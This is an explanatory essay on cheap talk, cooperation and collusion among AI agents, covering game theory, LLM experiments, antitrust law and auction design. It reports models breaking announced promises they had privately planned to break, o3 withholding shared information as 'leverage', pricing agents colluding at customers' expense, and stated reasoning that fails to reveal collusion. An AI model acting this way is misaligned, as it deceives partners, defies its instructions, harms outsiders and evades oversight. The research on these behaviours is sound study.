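Agents don't need proof of each other's plans if none of them would gain by lying. If two colleagues, A and B, have to choose the same file format, B can believe A's message "I will use CSV" because A has no reason to say it and then use something else. Coordination is harder when one option is safe and the other gives a better result, but only if everyone chooses it.

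The stag hunt that El Mir and colleagues used to test deceptive players is a game of this kind. Its four players get 10 points each if they all hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, those who hunt stag get nothing, while a player who hunts hare always gets 3 points. Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, but so is everyone hunting hare, because a player who switched to stag alone would get nothing.

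Let p be the chance that the other three all hunt stag. Hunting stag then earns 10p on average, so it beats hunting hare if p is more than 0.3. If the other three choose independently, each must hunt stag with a probability of more than about 0.67, because 0.67³ is about 0.3.

| Chance that each other player hunts stag | Chance that all three do | Average points from stag | Points from hare |
|---|---|---|---|
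| 50% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 3 |
| 60% | 21.6% | 2.16 | 3 |
| 70% | 34.3% | 3.43 | 3 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 7.29 | 3 |

With ten players, each of the other nine would need to hunt stag with a probability of about 0.87. Talk can help without proving anything, because a message only has to make the players confident enough in each other to pass that threshold.

### Self-committing and self-signalling messages

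Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two properties that make a statement about one's plans credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and Susan says which restaurant she is going to. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe her. Her message therefore has both properties.

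The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise can have the first property without the second. His example is a two-player game, which Farrell and Rabin present as a hunt. Each cell gives Artemis's payoff and then Calliope's:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

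If Artemis says "I will hunt stag" and Calliope believes her, Artemis does best to keep her word, because she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. But even if Artemis planned to hunt rabbits, she would want Calliope to hunt stag, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. She has a reason to say "stag" whatever she plans, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from her message.

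Farrell and Rabin thought this argument had merit but suspected that talk would help anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that whether talk helps depends on when Artemis decides what to hunt. If she has already chosen rabbits, she has a reason to lie. If she speaks before choosing, she may expect Calliope to believe her, and then hunting stag is her best choice.

Aumann's objection doesn't apply to the four-player game, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. Experiments that use those payoffs therefore can't show whether AI agents would overcome the objection.

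### What people do

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on 252 people in Barcelona. The experiment used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten and two variations on them. In each pair, one person could send the other a written note saying which option they intended to choose. Charness also tested a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

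| Game and order of moves | Both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message and then choice | 86% |
| Stag hunt, sender chooses and then writes the message | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message and then choice | 2% |

When senders wrote their message before choosing a move, those who announced stag chose it 94% of the time. Farrell was right that the order matters, but results varied so much among the groups that chose first that Charness's strictest test found no significant difference between them and the groups without messages.

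Clark, Kay and Sefton found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, where both players sent messages. Charness reports that after both players in that experiment had announced stag, they chose it 50% of the time when the payoffs gave them a reason to lie and 96% of the time when the payoffs didn't. When Charness reused the payoffs that gave a reason to lie but let only one player send a message, both chose stag 84% of the time. The incentive to lie seems to matter, and the number of speakers may too.

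Having only one speaker also helps when people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Agranov's *Communication in Games* describes an experiment in which two players each preferred a different meeting point. They coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both announced a plan and 95% when only one did. A mediator could also break the tie. Talk helps much less in a stag hunt where only one player gains from the better outcome.

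### Promises that go against self-interest

The pricing game in which two sellers each charge 13 or 14 is also a prisoner's dilemma, because a seller earns more by charging 13 whatever the other does. So the message "I will charge 14" is not self-committing. It isn't self-signalling either, because each seller wants the other to charge 14 whatever price it plans to charge. The message therefore changed nothing in a single round.

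Talking does sometimes help people cooperate in such dilemmas. According to Agranov's survey, fixed messages about intended actions have little or no effect, but free written conversation helps and meeting face to face helps more. Farrell and Rabin suggest that many people want to cooperate if the other person does, which turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Whether an AI agent has this preference depends on its training and instructions.

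Repetition can also give agents a reason to cooperate, just as the prospect of more work can keep an agent honest. If two agents will probably meet again, each may do best to cooperate until the other defects (fails to cooperate). Talk can help them settle on this policy, but it can also help sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. If everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish agent will defect in that round, which weakens the reason to cooperate earlier.

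### One word between four models

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different language models play a four-player stag hunt. The models never hunted stag without a channel, but did so 96.7% of the time when each could first broadcast one word. In groups with two pairs of models from the same families, the channel raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%. The most common word was "stag", and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

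Incentives can explain much of this, because a player who expects the others to hunt stag gains by joining them. But some of the jump may have come from the prompts. The models with a channel were told to send a message that would "help you coordinate with others", while those without one were told to consider "the risk of coordination failure". Wording alone made a difference in El Mir and colleagues' version of the game.

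Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a game in which each player could put up to 20 tokens a round into a shared pot, and then pay to punish others. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it four ways, so each token returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Messages still raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum. With a multiplier of 4, each token returned 1 to its giver, so players lost nothing by contributing, and messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

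They report that messages lowered average earnings in the first version from 184.4 tokens to 127.5, and blame exploitation and punishment. But the figures for the second version are puzzling. Ten rounds of full contributions should have earned each player 800 tokens, but the reported average is 480, the amount six rounds would earn. If the games with messages were shorter, the fall in earnings may be due to fewer rounds rather than to the messages.

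### When messages correct a model's habits

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of small open models. In half of them, each agent could send a one-sentence message before every round. These are the shares of choices that were the better option for the partner:

| Game | Best choice for a selfish agent in a single round | No messages | Messages |
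|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 59% | 82% |
| Snowdrift | Do the opposite of the partner | 62% | 84% |
| Stag hunt | Do the same as the partner | 71% | 89% |
| Harmony | Cooperate | 70% | 90% |

If the messages had worked mainly through incentives, their effect should have varied much more. In Harmony, an agent does best by cooperating whatever its partner does, so it shouldn't need a message. Repetition could partly explain the increase in the prisoner's dilemma, since the agents didn't know when the game would end, but it doesn't explain why they needed messages in Harmony.

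The agents' habit of switching choices explains more. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents running Qwen and 83.2% of those running Granite switched their choice after every round. Messages mostly stopped this, and the switching rate across all four models fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, switched less to begin with, and messages barely changed how often they cooperated in the stag hunt.

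Part of the effect didn't depend on the message's content. When Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions, its partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 percentage points, and unrelated sentences about the sky and grass reduced it by 7. But the same sentences increased switching when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. These results may not carry over to larger models, which the study didn't test.

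### Broken promises

More capable models respond to incentives, but they don't all treat a promise the same way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models write a private plan, announce an action and then act, in six repeated games. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Where deception was most common, the models had privately planned over 90% of these breaches before making the announcement. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted all ten rounds. The models faced the same rules, so this difference probably came from their training.

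In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents announced how many fish they would take from a shared lake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 promised to take none and took five, reasoning that there was "no enforcement mechanism for announcements". In 4,724 of 8,815 broken promises, the agents didn't mention the promise in their reasoning.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that messages had less effect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt, as theory predicts. But messages often made coordination worse, particularly when the researchers gave agents selfish personalities.

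### When agents withhold free help

Agents may fail to help each other even when they are instructed to and lose nothing by it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and told them to maximise the group's revenue. An agent needed four pieces to complete a task, and other agents held most of them. A public directory showed who had each piece. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy.

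A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The researchers compared the models with this program, then automated either the requests or the sharing to find out what was going wrong. These are some of the results, as shares of the program's score:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
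| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but was bad at asking for it and finishing tasks. o3 could ask for information and finish tasks, but it often withheld information that others needed. Its private reasoning supports this interpretation, since 39.3% of the entries discussed withholding information or using it as leverage. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had nothing to bargain over.

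The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated, so the number of automatic requests may have been more than it could handle.

A selfish agent had no reason either to share or to refuse in this game, and the instructions favoured sharing, so the withholding seems to come from the models' existing habits. Explicit instructions to ask, share and submit raised o3's score from 17% to about 31% of the program's. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, raised it to about 49%. These models are now old, but the test is still useful for newer agents, because a channel helps little if agents won't send what others need.

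### Agents that defect together

Similar agents can coordinate more easily, as the same-family pairs did in the silent stag hunt, but they can also coordinate on a bad choice. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same decision, so there may be no agent that keeps cooperating.

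Anthropic gives no figures for this experiment and doesn't compare it with a version without messages, so it is unclear whether talking made things worse. Incentives could also explain the result if the agents knew when the game would end. In one of Madmoun and Lahlou's three-round games, an agent whose partner had cooperated twice defected in the last round because it had no future cooperation to protect.

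Agents can also carry this reasoning into games where it doesn't fit. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play several short games, then gave them lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 had written about the results. In a later ten-round game, these agents earned 27.4% less than agents with no earlier games or lessons. One defected from the first round, citing what it had learned about the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents that had played the same earlier games earned 63% more.

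## When does agreement between agents harm outsiders?

Two colleagues who agree on a file format leave nobody else worse off, but two sellers who agree on a price can harm their customers, even if both sellers are honest. In the pricing game from the start, agents A and B each charge 13 or 14 for an item that costs them 10. Suppose A proposes that neither ever charge less than 14, and B accepts. Both mean what they say and keep their word, and they earn more at the expense of their ten customers, who took no part in the conversation.

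Here the customers lose what the sellers gain. But if one customer would pay at most 13.50 and stops buying, the customers lose 9.50 and the sellers gain only 6. More honest agents would make this worse for customers, because each seller could rely more on the other's promise. Bidders in an auction can do similar harm by agreeing not to compete, and so can agents that approve each other's work without checking it.

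### What holds a price agreement together

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit competition among themselves. The members don't need a contract or court to enforce the agreement if each expects to lose more later from undercutting the others than it would gain immediately.

If B charges 14, A can charge 13 and earn 30 instead of 20, a one-time gain of 10. Suppose B responds by charging 13 from then on. A then earns 15 a round instead of 20, so it loses 5 in every later round. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, A can expect nine more and would lose 45 in total, so it keeps to the agreement. With a 50% chance, A would expect to lose only 5, so it would undercut B. The agreement holds if the chance of another round is more than two in three.

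More sellers make this harder, because each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to win. These are the figures when the sellers split the same ten customers and the chance of another round is 90%:

| Sellers | Each earns at 14 | One-time gain from undercutting | Expected later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 22 | 18 |

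Larger groups of language models also took longer to collude in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Pairs of agents running a small open model took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting high prices, groups of three took 208, and groups of four took 542. Groups of five didn't reach them within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. The numbers in the table are invented, so it is a coincidence that both limits fall at five. Five may not be a general limit, since Anthropic saw collusion in experiments with three to eight agents.

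Differences between sellers also weaken a cartel. In the same study, similar agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when some agents were less patient than others, and to 7% when agents had unequal access to data. An impatient seller cares less about later losses, so the others can't deter it as easily.

### Why unverifiable sales reports can help a cartel

In the pricing game, B notices at once when A undercuts it, because all of B's customers leave. If A could hide its lower price for four rounds, it would gain about 34 and then lose about 33, so it would cheat. Many real sellers can hide their prices by offering private discounts. A rival whose sales fall can't tell whether somebody has cheated or customers are buying less.

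The economists Awaya and Krishna studied this problem in *On communication and collusion* (2016). In their model, which comes from George Stigler's 1964 work, sellers compete repeatedly but cannot see their rivals' prices or sales. They identified conditions under which cheap talk about sales allows nearly perfect collusion, while every equilibrium without talk falls short of it by at least some fixed amount.

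As a simplified example, suppose each seller's monthly sales are equally likely to be high or low, mostly for reasons that affect both sellers. If both keep to the agreed price, their sales match in 95% of months. If B secretly cuts its price, B's sales no longer predict A's, and A's chance of a low month rises only from 50% to 55%. A can therefore infer almost nothing from a low month about whether B cut its price. If A started a price war after every low month, it would punish an honest partner half the time.

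Now suppose that both sellers simultaneously announce at the end of each month whether their sales were high or low, and that they start a price war if the announcements differ.

- If B has kept to the price, telling the truth matches A's announcement 95% of the time, and lying matches it 5% of the time. B therefore tells the truth.
- If B has cut its price, it no longer knows what A will announce. Its best guess is "low", which is wrong 45% of the time.

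Cheating now raises the risk of a price war from 5% to 45%. Neither seller can verify the other's report, but they can detect cheating by comparing the two. The more often honest sellers' reports match, the fewer price wars they start by accident.

The result assumes that sellers care enough about future profits and can report every period. It also assumes that their sales move closely together when their prices are similar and less closely when one of them undercuts. If undercutting made their sales more alike, comparing reports wouldn't expose it. The theorem shows only that a collusive equilibrium exists. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which everyone ignores the reports.

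Reports can help a cartel even if the true figures come out later. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2019) models sellers who have agreed on how to divide the market. If one of them unexpectedly sells too much, an early report lets them shift sales back to the others, so they have less need for a price war.

### Experiments with and without messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) ran markets in which five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 100 dollars to a buyer and 80 to a seller, and each agent could trade one lot a round. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message a round to all the other sellers. In another ten, sellers couldn't send messages. The prompts didn't suggest using the messages to fix prices.

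| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices than silent sellers, and their prices became more alike over the session, but they earned less in total. Dividing the profits by the margin on each lot suggests that they made only about 40 of a possible 150 trades, compared with about 80 for the silent sellers. Their high prices seem to have lost them many sales, which was bad for the buyers too.

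The 95% confidence intervals overlap for both price and profit, which weakens this evidence. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five lots on each side, any price between $80 and $100 would have let every worthwhile trade go through. A price above $90 therefore doesn't by itself show that the sellers formed a cartel, since they could have just bargained well.

Pressure from management affected prices more than the channel did. When a chief executive threatened in a message to "decommission" sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was monitoring their messages lowered it to $86.24, but when the sellers received both messages, the average was $96.16.

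Anthropic's pricing game gives clearer evidence of an agreement. Agents with a private back-channel soon agreed on price floors, and in the first round one of them also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". Dividing up customers this way would reduce the competition each agent faced even if nobody mentioned a price. Anthropic does not report price levels for these agents or for those that could only match each other through public listings, so it is unclear how much more customers paid when the agents could talk.

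Messages between agents may mainly speed up collusion. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models colluded within 400 rounds without being told to coordinate. When the models could communicate, they formed price agreements within 30 rounds.

### High prices without any messages

If sellers can see each other's prices, they can respond to a price cut without communicating. Suppose A lowers its price to 13 in the morning and B matches it by lunch. A has gained a few hours of extra sales but lost the higher margin for good, so it may prefer not to cut its price.

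*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents reached high prices without instructions to collude. The agents' written plans suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation, and when a price did fall, the response looked like punishment. Small changes in the prompts substantially changed prices. According to Cao and Hu, GPT-4 agents in these experiments came close to the most profitable collusive prices within 100 rounds, while an older kind of learning program needs hundreds of thousands or even millions of rounds.

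What agents can see also affects whether they keep prices high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In this market, most ordinary learning programs eventually priced close to cost. Language models that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Models that saw only summaries and revised a mix of prices every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

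When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agents, one would sometimes set a high price and the other would regularly undercut it, but both still charged well above cost. An observer might mistake the undercutting for healthy competition. The researchers conclude that an auditor needs to look at how a company has deployed its agent, as well as the prompt and the model.

Sellers may not even need to watch each other if they take advice from the same model. Cao and Hu analyse two sellers who ask one language model whether to charge a high or a low price and always follow its advice. In one version of their game, each seller earns 3 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. A seller deciding alone would always choose the low price.

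The model has an inclination towards one price or the other, and its answers follow this inclination with a probability called output fidelity. Suppose the inclination is equally likely to be high or low in any round:

| Output fidelity | Sellers get the same advice | Average profit after "high" | Average profit after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% of the time | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| 70% | 58% of the time | 2.37 | 2.63 |

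The provider then retrains the model on these results. At 90% fidelity, a seller told to charge a high price usually has a rival who got the same advice, so high prices appear to work better and the model recommends them more often. At 70%, the sellers' prices differ too often, and retraining pushes the model towards low prices.

Cao and Hu prove that below a critical level of fidelity, prices always end up low. Above it, they can end up high or low, depending on the model's initial inclination. Sellers who want consistent advice will choose settings that raise fidelity. Infrequent retraining can also help high prices persist, because a large batch of results averages out the random runs that might have tipped the model back towards low prices. The revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), adds that using different AI providers, introducing randomness or following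 the advice less closely would push prices down. The result is theoretical and assumes two sellers who follow the AI's advice and a provider that learns from both, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how common it is.

Closing the private channel would stop agents from explicitly agreeing on a minimum price, dividing up customers or comparing secret sales figures. Closing it probably matters most where sellers can't see each other's prices, as in Awaya and Krishna's model. It may only delay collusion where prices are public, and it doesn't stop sellers from colluding through a shared adviser.

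Reading agents' stated reasoning is not a reliable way to detect collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and found that how much a model colluded was separate from how faithfully its stated reasoning reflected its behaviour. Intervening to correct prices has had mixed results. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez) found that vetoing prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's stayed above it under every kind of intervention tested.

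Closing a channel can also remove evidence. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes two British poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and programmed their pricing software to follow the agreement. When the software failed, employees complained to each other by email, which left investigators a written record of the deal. Agents that match prices through public listings may leave no such record.

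### Why the law treats some information differently

American cartel law depends on evidence of an agreement. The Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and each of these requires two or more parties to agree. As the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains, this requirement has long made it difficult to act against a few sellers who reach the same prices just by watching one another.

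An agreement between rivals to fix prices is illegal "per se", meaning that a court doesn't need proof of harm. An exchange of information between rivals is often lawful, though courts can treat it as evidence of a price agreement. The Supreme Court condemned an exchange among hardwood producers in 1921 and allowed one among makers of maple flooring in 1925. The flooring makers had shared averages and details of past sales and made them public.

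Average prices are less useful to a cartel than individual sellers' prices. If twenty sellers have agreed to charge 14 and one secretly charges 13, the average falls to 13.95. The average doesn't show who cheated, and if it is published three months late, it is little help in retaliating. A private list of each seller's current prices would identify the cheat immediately. Public prices would too, but they also show customers where to find the lower price.

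Some exchanges of information help buyers. Hovenkamp points out that buyers and sellers of commodities use continuously posted prices as a reference when they make a deal. A baker who learns that demand across the city is rising can bake more, so fewer shops run out of bread. A newcomer who sees high margins may open a bakery. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that industry surveys help companies compete more effectively. But it also cites the Department of Justice's settlement with Agri Stats, a company that allegedly helped meat producers raise prices and cut output by spreading sensitive information.

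### Shared pricing software in the United States

The best-known American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The Justice Department accused the company of using the landlords' confidential data to reduce competition, and they reached a settlement in November 2025. According to the department, the settlement restricts how RealPage can use or share competitors' nonpublic data. It also bars RealPage from running market surveys for its pricing products or helping landlords discuss pricing strategies.

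MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported court approval in May. Under the settlement, RealPage can't use competitors' sensitive nonpublic data to calculate rents or train its models on data from active leases.

A related decree shows how the Department of Justice distinguishes public from private information. An asking rent is public if the landlord would give it to anyone who reasonably appears to be looking for a flat. Sensitive information that one competitor gets from another is public only if the general public can easily get it too. Data behind a paid subscription can still count as public. Critics think this is too permissive, and one told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

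Courts don't fully agree on shared pricing software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used the same pricing program, because they were free to reject its recommendations. Hovenkamp thinks the ruling was wrong because the hotels followed the recommendations most of the time. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived claims about shared pricing software in the third quarter of 2026. The court emphasised allegations about nonpublic data and common recommendations. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* says that courts have generally been more receptive to claims about pooled confidential data than to claims about public data or a company's own data.

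The Justice Department takes a stricter view than the Ninth Circuit. *Collusion By Code* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the department has argued that sharing a pricing algorithm can be illegal per se, even if the algorithm only recommends prices. A department official has also warned of criminal cases where competitors knew the tool would use their confidential data to set one another's prices. California has gone further in one respect by prohibiting anyone who distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing others to adopt its prices.

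Companies have less general guidance than they used to. The American Action Forum notes that the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The Department of Justice asked specifically whether businesses needed guidance on algorithmic pricing and data sharing.

### Europe and the problem of AI agents

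European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. The 2016 Eturas case concerned a shared booking platform in Lithuania that automatically capped the discounts travel agencies could offer. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it (Mondaq, *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*). The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also address algorithmic pricing (Mondaq, *When Bots Set Prices*).

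On September 3, 2026, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how dominant companies may treat their rivals. According to the Commission's announcement, they are meant to help companies work out whether they are dominant, alone or jointly. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* quotes a footnote stating that algorithms are expected to lead to more findings of joint dominance through tacit coordination, meaning coordination without an agreement. But the guidelines concern practices that drive out competitors. Two agents that tacitly keep prices high may benefit if a new competitor also charges high prices, so the guidelines may not apply to them.

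Competition authorities have started to look at AI agents specifically. France's Autorité de la concurrence examined competition in the AI agents sector in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. Britain's competition authority calls it "agentic collusion" when rival companies' agents interact in ways that weaken competition.

Suppose two companies each tell an agent to maximise profit, and the agents agree on a price floor over a private channel without telling anyone. European authorities have repeatedly said that companies are responsible for their automated systems. Liability is less clear in the United States. Hovenkamp writes that it depends on what the human participants agreed to, and in this case they agreed to nothing. If the agents only match each other's public prices, there may be no agreement even between the agents.

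## Which rules make honest messages pay?

A marketplace can choose rules under which lying doesn't help, even though it can't make agents honest. Suppose agent A is selling an item worth either 0 or 80 to it, and agent B values the item at either 20 or 100. Each value is equally likely, and each agent knows only its own. The marketplace asks both agents for their values and, if B reports the higher one, sets the price halfway between the two reports.

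This rewards lying, though it looks fair. If the item is worth 0 to A and A says so, the price is 10 or 50, depending on B, so A earns 30 on average. If A claims 80 instead, it loses the sale when B's value is 20 but gets 90 when B's value is 100, for an average of 45. B has a similar reason to pretend the item is worth only 20 to it. If both pretend, the marketplace blocks a sale that would have created 100 in value.

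Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses this example and works out a rule that removes the temptation:

| | B reports 100 | B reports 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports 0** | They trade at 50 | They trade 5/6 of the time, at 20 |
| **A reports 80** | They trade 5/6 of the time, at 80 | No trade |

If A's value is 0, it now earns 33.3 on average whether it tells the truth or claims 80, so it gains nothing by lying. The marketplace achieves this by giving more to an agent that admits it is eager and by randomly cancelling some sales when only one side is eager. The cancelled sales are a loss, as is common when two parties trade with private limits.

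A rule like this is incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by lying if the others are honest. When the rules also recommend actions, Myerson requires that no agent gain by disobeying.

The rule works only if the agents report separately. If A learned of B's report of 100 before making its own, A would earn 50 by being honest and about 67 on average by claiming 80. The marketplace therefore needs a private channel to each agent and has to keep the agents from sharing information before they report.

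### The revelation principle

Agents might bargain under far more complicated rules, with many rounds of offers and unlimited chat. According to the revelation principle, any equilibrium they reach has the same outcomes as honest reporting under some incentive-compatible rule. A designer looking for the best rules can therefore consider only those that make honesty an equilibrium.

The double auction shows why. In the equilibrium described earlier, a buyer with a limit of 750 bids two-thirds of that plus 100, or 600. A trusted mediator could ask the buyer for its limit and enter the bid of 600 for it. If the buyer claimed a limit of 600 instead, the mediator would bid 500. The buyer can't gain from this lie, because it could then also have gained by bidding 500 in the original auction, and the original bids would not have been an equilibrium.

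The mediator in effect exaggerates for both sides, so the same deals fail as before, and honest messages don't by themselves improve the outcome.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973. Several researchers then extended it independently, and Myerson developed its most general form.

The principle doesn't guarantee that agents will choose the honest equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* notes that the same rules can have several equilibria, as the double auction does, and that some may involve very little trade. The principle also assumes that the mediator keeps the reports secret and does what it promised.

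### Second-price auctions and bidder rings

Suppose three agents want an hour on a fast server, which is worth 10 to A, 9 to B and 4 to C. Each sends the auctioneer a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, A wins, pays 9 and gains 1.

A's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If A bid 8, it would miss out on an hour it could have had for 9. If B bid 11, it would win but pay 10 for an hour it values at 9. Each agent does best by bidding honestly whatever the others bid, which makes the auction strategy-proof. This is stronger than incentive compatibility, because an agent doesn't have to assume that the others are honest.

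Language models don't always bid truthfully under these rules. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, bid its true value. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model mostly bid too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too much, as people tend to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more truthfully when the instructions described the same auction as a rising price and had them choose when to drop out. These models are old, and newer ones that reason well probably make fewer such mistakes.

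Now suppose A and B talk before the auction, and B agrees to bid nothing. A still bids 10 but pays only 4, so it gains 6. It can pay B 2.50 for staying out. Both are then better off, and the seller gets 4 instead of 9.

Members of this kind of agreement, called a ring, have little reason to break it. Marshall and Marx explain in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that the ring's strongest member bids as it would without the ring, so the others gain nothing by bidding against it. To beat A, B would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, A would have to lower its bid to just above 4 to get the same benefit, so B could break its promise and win by bidding 5.

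Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, found that rings of colluding bidders can work at any size in second-price auctions, and that each member earns more as the ring grows. The seller's best response is to set a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. With a reserve of 7, A would pay 7 instead of 4. But if no bidder had valued the hour at more than 6, the seller would have sold nothing.

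This gives an auctioneer good reason to let each bidder talk to it privately but restrict talk among the bidders. Banning direct messages may not be enough, because bids can carry messages too. In the American radio spectrum auctions that Marshall and Marx describe, bids ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, and bidders soon learned to use the last three digits as signals. An auctioneer could prevent this by accepting only round numbers.

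Marshall and Marx also suggest hiding who has registered to bid. If bidders can register under several names, A might win under a name that B doesn't recognise and keep B's share of the gains. B then has less reason to join a ring. In one timber auction they describe, the winner never gave its partners the promised logs, and the head of one partner company became the government's main witness. Anonymity among agents usually causes problems for a marketplace, but it can also make it harder to sustain a ring. Hiding names is less effective against cartels whose members regularly deal with each other in other ways.

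### When the auctioneer cheats

Hiding information from bidders also gives the auctioneer more room to cheat. In the server auction, the auctioneer could tell A that the second-highest bid was 9.9. A would pay 9.9 instead of 9 and suspect nothing, because somebody might well have bid that much.

A's bill has what Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an "innocent explanation". They call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that always leave each bidder with such an explanation. They cite a real case in which a Connecticut auctioneer admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was well above the second-highest bid.

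Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction designed to maximise revenue can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three:

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Honesty is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the auctioneer can't inflate the price because A pays its own bid. But A then has to guess how far below 10 to bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. When B drops out at 9, the auctioneer could pretend that B is still bidding, but it doesn't know A's limit, and A will drop out too if the price goes too high. With the right reserve price, this risk outweighs the likely gain.

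The theorem assumes that the bidders' values are independent and equally uncertain, that only the winner pays, and that the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately. An ascending auction takes many rounds, but software agents can complete them quickly, so it may suit agents better than it suits people. Akbarpour and Li note that some advertising auctions have only milliseconds to run, which is too little time for an ascending auction.

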